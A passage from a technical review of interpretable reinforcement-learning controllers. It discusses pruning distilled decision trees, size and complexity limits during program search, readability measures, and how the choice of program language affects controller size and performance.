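|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,676 | −134 | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 43 | 231 | 51% | 96% |
| 7 | 54 | 235 | 82% | 99% |
| 13 | 56 | 183 | 79% | 93% |
| 26 (uncut) | 169 | 215 | 93% | 94% |

Without re-tuning, even 13 rules seem too few. After re-tuning, four are enough, and only the two-rule tree fails. The re-tuned 13-rule tree performed worse than the four-rule tree, although it contains the same four rules and should be able to imitate them. This is probably because it has more constants, which the search tuned less well.

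In another task, a motor at the last joint of a five-part arm has to lift the arm's tip to a set height. Dhebar and colleagues re-tuned a tree with four tests and recorded 10,000 states from its runs. The tree never reached three of its nodes and never chose "no torque", one of its three actions. They removed the redundant tests and gave the two remaining leaves the actions the tree had mostly taken there. The pruned tree has a single test, which uses two of the ten state variables. It completed 99% of its runs, compared with 96% for the re-tuned tree and 89% for the original network.

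Like their cart-pole controller, this test requires awkward arithmetic, in this case a cube and a cube root. Re-tuning also produces new arbitrary constants, so it makes sense to round afterwards.

### Pruning under a guarantee

Sampled runs can miss rare emergencies here too. If a branch prevents a crash once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 test runs will need it. This matters far more for a car than for a toy lander. Some researchers therefore prune controllers in ways that provably preserve a guarantee, which requires a mathematical model of the system as well as a simulator.

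Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, worked on a cruise control that must never let its car get too close to the one in front, and should otherwise follow it as closely as possible. Their tool first computes every safe action for each state. They merge two leaves only if some action is safe in every state of both, and the new leaf keeps only such actions. For example, if one leaf allows only braking and the other allows braking or neutral, the merged leaf allows only braking. Labelling a leaf with its most common action would break the safety guarantee, because a leaf where neutral is safe in eight of ten states would then allow it in all ten.

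The tool then looks for the best controller within the remaining choices and writes it as a tree. Every version is safe, but the car follows less closely:

| Pruning | Nodes | Total following distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups under 20 states | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The last step makes the tree 11% smaller and more than triples the distance. With so little freedom left, the car presumably has to brake in many situations where it could have kept up. Even 1,131 nodes are far too many to read. Ashok and colleagues got a tree with 25 nodes by designing its tests by hand from the physics of braking.

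This approach led to the dtControl tools, the first of which, described in *dtControl* (2020), converts controllers from several synthesis tools into small trees. According to *dtControl 2.0* (2021), the next version represents a controller either exactly or by a subset of its safe actions. Both options preserve a guarantee of staying safe, but using a subset may lose a guarantee of reaching a goal. For example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms, each with a door to the exit and a door to the other room. Either door is acceptable, because the robot can still reach the exit afterwards. But a tree that always picks the connecting door sends the robot back and forth forever.

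In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) let the user set ε, the largest acceptable loss of performance, such as a drop in the probability of reaching the goal. For each test whose two outcomes are both leaves, the tool tries replacing the test with a single leaf and has a model checker calculate the exact value of the resulting tree, which avoids sampling noise. It keeps the replacement that loses the least performance and repeats the process until any further cut would bring the total loss above ε. Because the tool always compares the tree with the original optimum, the requirement can't drift as it does in Ringer and Tokic's rule.

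In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides south 10% of the time. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that can't affect the result, such as those for places the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21. Allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 reduces it to five. With this smallest tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and then down. A reader can remember that rule and knows exactly how much risk it adds.

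Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmark problems. It produced trees of at most 15 nodes, which they call an explainable size, for 15 problems with no loss allowed and for 30 with ε = 0.01. They didn't test whether readers could understand trees of that size. For 18 problems, a single node was enough at ε = 0.01, so the controller always takes the same action, or a random one if that action isn't available. Some of these problems hardly need a controller. In one, every strategy succeeds, yet the tool's previous version produced a tree with 1,317 nodes. Such cases show how much needless detail an exact tree can contain, but they also raise the average reduction above what a designer with a harder task should expect.

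Pruning was one of several steps in these reductions. Where it changed the tree, it removed on average 50% to 62% of the nodes with no loss allowed, and 74% to 78% with a loss of up to ε = 0.01 allowed. The tool applied pruning only to trees with fewer than 50 nodes, because each candidate cut needs a separate calculation. Kinská and colleagues also reimplemented a 2015 method based on visit counts, and found that it sometimes reduced performance by more than ε.

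These guarantees hold for the model, which may not match the real system. The tool by Kinská and colleagues also needs a finite list of states, and most of their benchmarks had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. Cart-pole has continuous states, so a designer would first have to divide them into cells and account for the error this introduces.

### Pruning a large tree or searching for a small one

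A small tree can perform well without resembling the best large one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best strategy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has a depth of 4. Another strategy takes 13.3 steps on average and fits into a tree of depth 2. It takes different actions in part of the maze, so pruning the larger tree branch by branch may never produce it.

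The tool dtPAYNT searches directly for the best tree up to a given depth. A comparison on 21 problems scored its trees against dtControl's exact trees, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best possible controller scores 1. On three problems, dtPAYNT found an optimal tree with between a half and a sixteenth as many tests. On another, its tree was 38 times smaller and scored 0.93. It did worse on problems that need deep trees, such as a maze where its best tree scored 0.76. The exact trees had not gone through lossy pruning, so the comparison shows that small, good trees often exist but doesn't show whether such pruning would find them.

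On two larger problems, the direct search failed to find a small tree with a reasonable score. Andriushchenko and colleagues then used it to shrink dtControl's trees instead, replacing one subtree at a time with the best smaller one it could find and accepting a total loss of 1%. This cut one tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour and the other from 841 to 452 in an hour, though the second is still unreadable. Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025) developed this combination into a separate method in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*.

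Kinská and colleagues come closest to directly comparing a search for a small tree with the reduction of a large one. Within 20 minutes per problem, dtPAYNT, which searches directly, solved 15 of their 38 benchmarks. In nine of those 15, its tree was larger than the one from their own tool, which builds a tree from a simplified controller and then prunes it. So direct search is worth trying first when a very small tree might be enough, and reducing a large tree is the better option when the search runs out of time.

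There is less evidence for trees distilled from neural networks. Pruning a deep tree by depth may work no better than training a shallow one. Many fitting algorithms choose each test from the top down without looking ahead, so on the same data, the top three layers of a deep tree are the same as a tree grown to depth three. Dhebar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their lunar-lander tree grown to depth three completed 42% of its landings, and the top three layers of a deeper tree completed 51%. Re-tuning raised the pruned tree to 96%, but they did not re-tune the shallow one, so the improvement is evidence for re-tuning, not for starting with a large tree.

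Training a small tree directly by trial and error, without a network to copy, is difficult. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, found that standard learning algorithms consistently failed to find the best tree, even in very simple tasks where the researchers already knew what it was. Ringer and Tokic didn't compare their pruned trees with trees that were kept small during training. They could do so by distilling the same lunar-lander network into a tree limited to 32 leaves from the start and comparing its score with the pruned tree's 206.4.

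## What do length and depth limits do during the search?

Pruning shrinks a program that is already too large. A designer can instead limit program size during the search, so that the search never produces such a program.

### Caps, penalties and frontiers

A hard cap excludes every program above a chosen size or depth. It guarantees a small program, but the designer has to guess the right size in advance. If the cap is four leaves, for example, the designer can't learn from the search that a fifth leaf would have doubled the return.

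A complexity penalty lets the search trade size against return:

`score = return − λ · size`

Here λ is the price of one leaf, in points of return. Suppose a search finds a 3-leaf program with a return of 480 and an 8-leaf program with a return of 495:

| λ per leaf | Score with 3 leaves | Score with 8 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 | 487 |
| 3 | 471 | 471 |
| 5 | 465 | 455 |

The five extra leaves add 15 points, so the smaller program scores higher once λ exceeds 3. This threshold applies only to this task, and doubling every reward would double it.

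A penalty can also hurt the search early on, when every program is poor. Suppose a one-leaf program that always pushes left earns 10 points, and a crude 3-leaf program earns 15. With λ = 3, their penalized scores are 7 and 6, so the search may discard the 3-leaf program, which it could have improved into the one with 480.

A designer can avoid both problems by keeping the best program found at each size. These programs form a frontier, on which a higher return always requires a larger program. The frontier can include programs that would not be selected at any penalty λ. If a 5-leaf program has a return of 485, it beats the 3-leaf program only when λ is below 2.5 and the 8-leaf program only when λ is above 3.33, so no value of λ makes it the best of the three. A designer who wants at most five leaves would still choose it.

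A designer can also fix the acceptable performance loss and let that determine the size. Kinská and colleagues do this while their tool builds a tree, before the pruning described in the previous section. The tool stops splitting a group of states once the actions in it are uniform enough, and a model checker then calculates how much performance the tree loses. If the loss is above the tolerance, the tool rebuilds the tree with a stricter stopping rule. After at most six attempts, it builds a tree with no early stopping.

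### Size and depth

A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between the top and a leaf, so a depth limit caps how many tests a reader must follow to trace one decision. The effort of reading the whole program depends on its total size. A depth limit of five allows a balanced tree with 32 leaves, but also a chain of five tests with only six leaves. A reader needs at most five comparisons to predict an action in either tree, but the balanced one has over five times as many outcomes to learn. A limit of 32 leaves, with no limit on depth, allows a chain 31 tests long.

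The right cap therefore depends on what the reader has to do. An operator who checks single decisions needs a shallow tree, and an engineer who has to approve the whole controller needs a small one. But depth tells the operator only the most tests a decision can take. If the first test of the five-test chain settles 90% of the states in real runs, the average decision takes at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 tests. A designer could penalize that average instead of capping depth.

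### Where to spend a few leaves

With only a few leaves available, it matters a great deal which distinctions the tree makes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees small enough for a solver to prove things about them. Their method, VIPER, uses the distillation loop from the first section, but samples the training examples in proportion to

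`weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)`

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return from taking action a once in that state and then following its usual policy. The minimum selects the worst action. The weight is close to zero when the pole is nearly upright, because either push is fine. It is large when the pole is about to fall, so the tree-fitting algorithm uses its splits on those states.

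Bastani and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong, giving the tree a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position, instead of the screen image. Scores run from −21 to 21. They grew trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest that reached each score:

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with the unweighted loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
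| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting reduces the size by a factor of 4 to 27. Even with VIPER, gaining the last point of the score, from 20 to 21, takes six times as many nodes. A tree that scores 20 still has 64 leaves to read.

In cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the full 200 points. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189. Each leaf holds a fixed output, so the tree has to approximate smoothly varying forces with a set of constants, and a tight limit on its size would probably lower the score substantially.

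Small trees are easier to inspect and repair. A 31-node tree for a simplified Pong played perfectly in test runs, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand, found a region where the tree chose a bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired controller never loses.

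Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, grow a tree directly by trial and error, without a network to copy. The tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf estimates the return of every action, and also keeps estimates for the two halves that each possible split would create. The value of a split is roughly

`P · (v_left · gain_left + v_right · gain_right)`

where P reflects how often the program reaches the leaf, v is the share of those visits that would fall on each side, and the gain is how much better that side's best action is than the leaf's current one. The leaf splits only if this value exceeds a threshold. After every step without a split, the threshold shrinks by 0.01%, and after a split it returns to its starting value. An older method by Pyeatt, which Roth and colleagues use for comparison, splits a leaf when its value estimates seem to come from two different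 groups of states, even if both groups need the same action.

On a task where a robot drives around obstacles to a goal, ten training runs of each version gave these averages:

| Method | Nodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for return | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

The 7-node trees had a moderately lower average return, mainly because one of the ten failed completely, with a return of about −103. The other nine averaged −18.8, almost the same as the 20-node trees. Four leaves are therefore enough for this task, but the tighter limit made the search less reliable. A designer who can repeat the training and discard failures would lose almost no performance.

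The threshold also acts partly as an indirect cap on tree size. In the size-tuned version, it started at 10 million and fell by 0.01% a step, which takes about 161,000 steps to reach 1. If a useful split is worth about one point, 500,000 steps of training leave time for three splits. Three splits make a tree of seven nodes, and all ten trees were that size. With the other settings tuned for return, thresholds above 100 million made the return collapse. Roth and colleagues explain that training then ends before the tree has made the splits it needs, and they expect longer training to help.

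### When the smaller program does better

A size limit can raise the return if the search runs on an imperfect simulator. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) considered industrial plants, where testing thousands of bad controllers on the real machine is undesirable. They trained neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system responds, then used those networks as the simulator in their search for control equations.

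The search keeps a population of equations, swaps parts between good ones, adjusts constants, and adds new random equations in each generation. To measure an equation's complexity, it adds 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for each division, 4 for each logical "and", logical "or" or absolute value, and 5 for each "if". No equation may exceed a complexity of 100 or a depth of 5. The search returns the best equation at each level of complexity instead of subtracting a penalty.

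The simplest equation for mountain car has a complexity of 1 and sets the force equal to the car's velocity, so the engine always pushes in the direction the car is already moving. This got the car up the hill from every starting position tested. At complexity 5 and above, the typical equation had a cost of 41.8 on the learned model (lower is better), compared with 41.0 for a neural network that would have a complexity of 1,581 if written out.

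In cart-pole, equations below complexity 5 did much worse than the network. Equations of complexity 13 or more came close on the learned model, at 27.5 against the network's 27.1. When Hein and colleagues switched to the benchmark's true dynamics, the typical equation beat the network from complexity 11 up. The same happened on a benchmark designed to be as hard as a real industrial plant, where the network's complexity was 43,617. As Hein and colleagues also suggest, the networks had probably learned to exploit errors in the model, which short equations were less able to do.

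This advantage depended on searching for equations with high return. A short equation can't reproduce everything a network does, and when Hein and colleagues fitted equations to imitate the network instead, the results were similar in mountain car, worse in cart-pole and very poor on the industrial benchmark.

The frontier equations from ten independent cart-pole searches used the same variables in nearly the same ratios, often differing only by an overall factor. This agreement gives an engineer some reason to think the ratios reflect the task rather than an accident of one search.

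### Useless rules that survive a penalty

A penalty doesn't always remove code that does nothing, even though such code loses points and earns none. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered lists of rules, in which the first rule whose conditions hold determines the action. Each list's score is its average return over five runs minus λ times the number of comparisons. *BASIL* also caps the number of rules and keeps an archive of the best program for each combination of rule count and average threshold.

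For cart-pole, the search found a single rule that earns the maximum of 500: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its turning speed is above −0.30, and otherwise push left. This is almost a mirror image of the tree by Custode and Iacca. The mountain car program has five rules and a default:

```
if velocity > 0:                                      push right
else if 0.30 < position < 0.60 and velocity > -0.07:  push left
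else if position > 0.30:                              push right
else if position < 0.60:                              push left
else if velocity > -0.03:                             push right
else:                                                 push left
```

Every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60, so the program never reaches the last two lines. The third line could apply only beyond 0.60, or to a car moving left at top speed near the summit. Neither happens in the standard task, because the run ends at 0.50 and a car that rolls back from there can't pick up that much speed before it passes 0.30. The program therefore reduces to "push right if the car is moving right, and otherwise push left". It uses seven comparisons where one would be enough, and this is the same idea as the simplest equation that Hein and colleagues found.

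The program for Acrobot, the two-part swinging arm, also has seven comparisons, but only two matter. Its first rule requires s[3] to be below −4, but in the standard version s[3] is the sine of an angle and can't go below −1. The second rule tests the same condition twice, and the third chooses the same action as the default. Shahnazari and colleagues still describe each of the three rules as having its own purpose.

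The penalty probably had little effect. The cart-pole program's score was only slightly below 500 with two comparisons, so λ must have been small, and differences between five-run averages can easily be larger than a small penalty. The search also stops once it finds a nearly optimal program, which took seven generations for mountain car. The mountain car program's score of −88.7, well ahead of Custode and Iacca's best tree, may also be partly luck, since each average covers only five runs.

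A simple remedy is to apply exact simplification to each candidate before counting its size. Hein and colleagues do a little of this by merging constants in some equations during the search. If size has a hard cap, merging also frees space for parts that affect the program's output.

### Finding the best small tree

All of these searches can miss a good small program. Exact methods can prove that they haven't, at least for small tasks. One such method is dtPAYNT, the tool by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which rules out large groups of trees at once. In their slippery maze, it would proceed roughly like this for a depth of 2:

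1. Compute the best controller of any kind.
2. Ask a logic solver whether a tree of depth 2 can represent it. None can.
3. Divide the possible trees into two groups, such as those that first go up and those that first go right, and compute the best controller that each group's actions allow.
4. Discard a group if even that controller is no better than the best tree found so far. Otherwise, check it with the solver and divide the group again if necessary.

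dtPAYNT works through depths 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting each search from the best tree at the previous depth, so finding the trade-off between depth and performance takes little extra computation. Fixing the controller first is a poor way to get a small tree, because a standard model checker doesn't favor the simpler of two controllers that perform equally well. In some tasks, dtPAYNT found an optimal controller that fits in a tree of depth 2, while the model checker's optimal controller didn't fit in depth 5.

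Finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) expresses the problem as one large optimization and reports that VIPER's trees aren't the best for their size. According to Kinská and colleagues, that approach doesn't scale beyond depth 3. *SPOT* (2025) shrinks the search by combining branch-and-bound, which similarly discards groups of candidates, with repeated improvement of the controller. These methods need a mathematical model of the task, while the grid search by Demirović and colleagues needs only a simulator.

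The definition of size also matters more with exact search, because the search will reduce the counted size even when that adds complexity that isn't counted. In dtPAYNT's trees, a leaf may name an action that isn't available in some states, and in those states the controller picks an available action at random. This makes the trees smaller, but a reader needs a separate list of the actions available in each state. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such a list usually exists anyway.

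### What should the penalty count?

Counting leaves or symbols treats each as equally hard to read. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to measure readability with a survey instead. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Each person answered eight questions, four about the formula's output or graph and four about how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. The 334 respondents, mostly students, academics and users of online forums, also rated their confidence in each answer.

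Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structural features, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a linear model:

`readability = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations − 3.4·non-arithmetic operations − 4.5·consecutive compositions`

Size counts all variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a consecutive composition is one such operation applied directly to another. The cart-pole program's weighted sum can be compared with a shorter expression:

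| | 0.9731*angle + 0.4128*speed | sin(cos(angle)) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | 3 |
| Operations | 3 | 2 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Consecutive compositions | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated readability | 76.2 | 66.2 |

A penalty on size alone would rank the second expression higher, but the survey formula rates the first ten points better. This fits the common objection that short programs can be dense, as do the weights Hein and colleagues chose without a survey.

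The numbers are rough, though. After merging similar formulas and dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, Virgolin and colleagues had only 73 data points. The model explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.545 on held-out data), with an average error of 26%, so a ten-point difference between two particular expressions is weak evidence that one is more readable. It also implausibly ranks a sum of seven weighted variables as more readable than sin(cos(angle)), because each further weighted variable lowers the score by only 1.8 points. The model can't be used to compare a branch with a multiplication, because the survey contained no if-else tests.

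Virgolin and colleagues then used the formula as a goal in a search for equations that predict data, and compared it with minimizing size. At the accurate end of the frontier, the equations found with the formula fitted the training data better on 12 of 13 data sets, though fewer of the differences held up on new data. These equations were often longer but contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. Nobody tested whether readers understood them better.

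A better penalty for control programs would probably count several things separately. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, an extra concept slowed readers far more than an extra line, which suggests penalizing a new derived quantity more heavily than another branch. The penalty should also count preprocessing. For example, Hein and colleagues' equations for the industrial benchmark use readings from several time steps earlier, each shifted and rescaled by its own constants, but their complexity measure leaves out the rescaling.

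### Short enough to learn

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) offers the most direct evidence that a program can be too long to help. The researchers had a program learn rules for winning noughts and crosses, then taught those rules to people through a disguised version of the game. To hide the familiar grid, this version has players claim territories on islands and win with a whole island or three matching resources.

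The rule for winning in one move is to make a winning move. The rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves the player with two "pairs" and the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is free. The rule for winning in three builds on the rule for two and has seven parts.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on 9 more, and then repeated the original 15 in rotated or mirrored form. During practice everyone saw the right answers, but only half also saw explanations based on the learned rules. Ai and colleagues analysed results from 58 people recruited online, leaving out those who started very well or very badly. People who saw explanations did better on two-move wins than those who didn't (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference on one-move wins, and people did worse on three-move wins after seeing them (p = 0.005).

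Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. A rule harms learners if it has more parts than they can take in. It doesn't help them if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. They estimate that work by counting the symbols a person would have to handle. The one-move rule is short but saves no work. The two-move rule is short enough, and it saves work because the player counts pairs instead of looking ahead through the opponent's replies. The three-move rule also saves work, but it is too long.

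The exact limits are less certain than the pattern. Ai and colleagues estimated that people could manage two to four parts, based on how much of the strategy participants could describe afterwards, so the estimate comes from the same experiment it is used to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. A student group that played the new game had only nine usable participants. Participants also had to remember the rules, whereas someone reading a controller can keep it on the screen. The result therefore supports a tight cap mainly for programs that people have to memorize, such as a procedure an operator might need in an emergency.

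People don't always prefer the shorter version. Roth and colleagues justify small trees partly with psychological research in which people favoured simpler explanations, other things being equal. But *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* found no strong preference for short rules when people judged how plausible learned rules were, and in some domains it found a weak preference for longer ones. A longer rule may seem more convincing because it gives more reasons. This matters if the aim is to get a controller accepted, but it doesn't show that longer rules make the controller's actions easier to predict. If a short program seems too bare to trust, the designer can explain it in a comment without changing its actions or its return.

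## How much does the choice of language matter?

The choice of language affects how long a program has to be and which programs a search can find at all. A size limit counts symbols, but how much each symbol can do depends on the language. For example, the rounded cart-pole rule, 2*angle + speed ≤ 0, is a single test if the language allows weighted sums. If it allows only one variable per test, no tree of any size reproduces the rule exactly.

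### What a grammar makes short

A well-designed domain-specific language (DSL) makes common ideas in its domain short to write and irrelevant ones long or impossible. Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, illustrate this with FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples. Its language has one operation for extracting a substring, which locates each end of the substring by the text to its left and right. FlashFill's designer avoided a general-purpose language such as Python because a program search could combine Python's many functions in unintuitive ways.

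The languages that researchers use for control programs differ in what they make short:

| Language | What a test can check | Loops | Memory | What an action can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel | Whether a neighbouring cell is clear, or a marker is here | "While" and "repeat" | The current line of the program | One move, one turn, or one marker put down or picked up |
| MicroRTS | Facts about units, such as how many there are | Over the player's units | None between turns | An order such as "harvest" or "attack" |
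| Verma and colleagues' racing language | Weighted sums of sensor readings | None | Recent sensor readings | The output of a PID controller |
| Python | Anything | Any | Any | Anything |

Karel's loops also serve as memory. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) shows a robot going up and down a staircase, at points where it senses the same neighbouring cells in both directions. A decision tree that reads only those cells has to choose the same action both times. A Karel program can choose differently because it has reached a different line. This helps the robot, but a reader who wants to predict its next action has to know the current line as well as the state.

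A state machine makes the memory explicit by dividing a program into named modes. In one that Rajabpour and colleagues describe, a parked car starts by driving forward and to the left. When it comes within 0.30 of the car in front, it reverses to the right, and it alternates between the two modes until it can get past and straighten up. A reader only has to track the current mode and a few tests on single variables. But good programs were hard to find. Across 30 searches, the programs got out of the training spaces 26% of the time, compared with 86% for neural networks. In tighter spaces both did badly, with the programs at 16% and the networks at 18%.

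The racing language belongs to a more general one in which "peek" reads a sensor at a chosen earlier step and "fold" combines recent readings, for example by adding them up. With this language, Verma and colleagues found the following program for cart-pole:

```
if sum of recent cart positions > turning speed:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The program has one test and no constants, but it is hard to understand. It never reads the pole's angle, it compares distances with a speed of rotation, and a reader has to track where the cart has been to predict its action. Two versions of the search averaged 183 and 143 points out of 200, both short of the pass mark of 195. Bastani and colleagues' one-test tree scored all 200 points using only the current state, so the task doesn't need this memory.

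For racing, the general language was too large to search. Within 12 hours, Verma and colleagues' search found no program that could finish the race. It succeeded once they restricted the grammar to PID controllers joined by if-then-else. They also tried the restricted grammar without "if":

| | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 s | 109.7 s |
| PID controllers with branches | 61.6 s | 158.9 s |
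| PID controllers without branches | 61.6 s | 165.1 s |

The programs with branches are 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Removing "if" from the language adds only 0.04 seconds on the easier track and about 6 seconds on the harder one. A designer who cares about readability could reasonably leave it out. Verma and colleagues' rule is to choose the program with fewer branches when two lap times are within a second of each other, yet the acceleration program they print for the easier track has a branch. Perhaps the simpler version never came up in the search.

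### One oblique test or a staircase

On a plot with the pole's angle along the bottom and its turning speed up the side, the rule 2*angle + speed ≤ 0 divides the states along a sloping line. Axis-aligned tests can draw only horizontal and vertical lines, so they have to approximate the slope with steps:

```
if pole_angle <= -0.1:       limit = 0.3
else if pole_angle <= 0:     limit = 0.1
else if pole_angle <= 0.1:   limit = -0.1
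else:                        limit = -0.3

if turning_speed <= limit:   push left
else:                        push right
```

Each limit is correct in the middle of its strip of angles and wrong by up to 0.1 radians per second at the edges. An ordinary decision tree has no variables like "limit", so it has to repeat the last test in each strip. With k strips of equal width between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, roughly the range in which a run continues, the tree needs 2k − 1 tests, and its largest error is 0.4/k:

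| Strips | Tests | Leaves | Largest error in the switching speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 15 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 79 | 80 | 0.01 |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves. Adding variables also makes the tree larger. If the sum included the cart's velocity too, dividing each of two variables into four strips would take 31 tests.

But a controller can perform well without reproducing the sloping line. Custode and Iacca's cart-pole tree solved the task with two axis-aligned tests. The staircase comes mainly from distillation, which trains a tree to copy the boundaries of a neural network that wasn't restricted to the tree's language. A search that scores programs by return can find a different rule that is short in that language.

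The oblique test also takes more work to apply, because the reader has to multiply and add, while the tree with four strips takes at most three comparisons of one number with another. Kohler and colleagues (2025) cite experiments outside the field of control in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those experiments don't establish whether one oblique test is easier to read than the 15 simple ones that replace it.

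### INTERPRETER's compromise

In INTERPRETER, the distillation tool that Kohler and colleagues built, a test can compare a threshold with one variable or with the difference between two, which is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. For example, its program for the video game Pong includes the test "Player.y − Ball.y ≤ −0.59". The reader doesn't have to multiply anything, and the difference is easy to recognize as the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball.

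INTERPRETER first removes variables that never change. It then calculates the difference between every remaining pair and adds the results to the data as extra variables. This lets a standard algorithm for axis-aligned trees fit the oblique tests with almost no modification. The tool runs ten rounds of the usual distillation loop and keeps the tree that performs best.

The number of differences grows quickly, because p variables form p(p − 1)/2 pairs. In the submarine game Seaquest, 172 variables give 14,706 differences. Removing the constant variables leaves 54 variables and 1,431 differences. Without this step, the tool ran out of memory on the games with the most variables.

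Kohler and colleagues tested the tool on eight Atari games, giving it the positions of objects instead of screen images. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat the neural networks in six of the games. When the researchers allowed only axis-aligned tests, no tree came close to the networks' performance, even with many nodes. This fits the staircase argument, since these games depend on where objects are relative to each other.

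In the same ablation, weighting the training examples by importance, as VIPER does, made little difference in Pong. One explanation Kohler and colleagues suggest is that their trees, unlike VIPER's, use oblique tests.

Differences between variables don't help with every task. No program of up to 64 nodes matched the network in Tennis, or in two simulated robot tasks, Walker2d and Hopper. INTERPRETER's programs matched their network in HalfCheetah, but Ringer and Tokic's tree did much worse than its network there, so success may depend on which network the tool copies. The language also can't express the cart-pole rule used in one test, because that rule adds two variables and gives one of them a weight of 2.

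Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy to understand because they represent distances along one axis. This holds for most tests in the programs they print. But three tests in the Seaquest program combine a horizontal position with a vertical one, as in "Shark_0.y − Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24", and the result isn't a distance along either axis.

In a farming task, INTERPRETER copied an expert's fertilizer schedule, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units about 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program always takes the same actions as the expert, but its tests subtract days, grain weight, growth stage and biomass from the amount of nitrogen. A list of three dates would have been far easier to read. A designer could prevent such tests by allowing differences only between quantities of the same kind, such as two horizontal positions. This would also roughly halve the number of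 possible differences in a game like Seaquest.

### How people rated and edited the programs

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four programs for playing Pong, each from a different system: one from INTERPRETER, a set of polynomials from INSIGHT, a long list of if-then rules from SCoBots, and nine weighted logical rules from NUDGE. Participants rated each program from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, whether they could follow how it chose an action, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings on every question, and NUDGE's came second.

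These ratings are weak evidence about languages. Participants were told that they didn't have to read the programs carefully, and nobody had to predict an action. The programs also differed greatly in length, and in naming too, so the ratings reflect those differences as well as language. INTERPRETER's program took up a few lines, while the SCoBots rules ran to dozens of conditions with constants given to four decimal places. Both programs originally returned "LEFT" and "RIGHT" for a paddle that moves up and down. Participants saw INTERPRETER's program with these changed to "UP" and "DOWN", while the SCoBots program kept them, with a note explaining what they meant.

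Kohler and colleagues then edited three programs themselves. Seaquest gives no reward for each diver the submarine collects, so both the network and its copy failed to bring divers to the surface. They added one line at the top of the program to return "UP" whenever a diver is on board, which raised the share of runs that saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. But this edit overrides the program without requiring anyone to understand it, and an engineer could put the same line in front of a neural network.

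The Pong edit is better evidence of readability. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in the normal game, so the mistake did no harm until the researchers changed the game so that the opponent stood still after hitting the ball. They fixed the test by replacing "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y". The corrected program played just as well in the normal game, and its performance no longer dropped in the modified one. The mistake would have been much harder to correct in a neural network, but the people who fixed it had also designed the tool and already knew about the problem.

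For Tennis, they distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and joined them with a check for which side the player was on. The combined program outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes. All three edits show that an expert can usefully change such code, but not how often another reader would find the right line to change.

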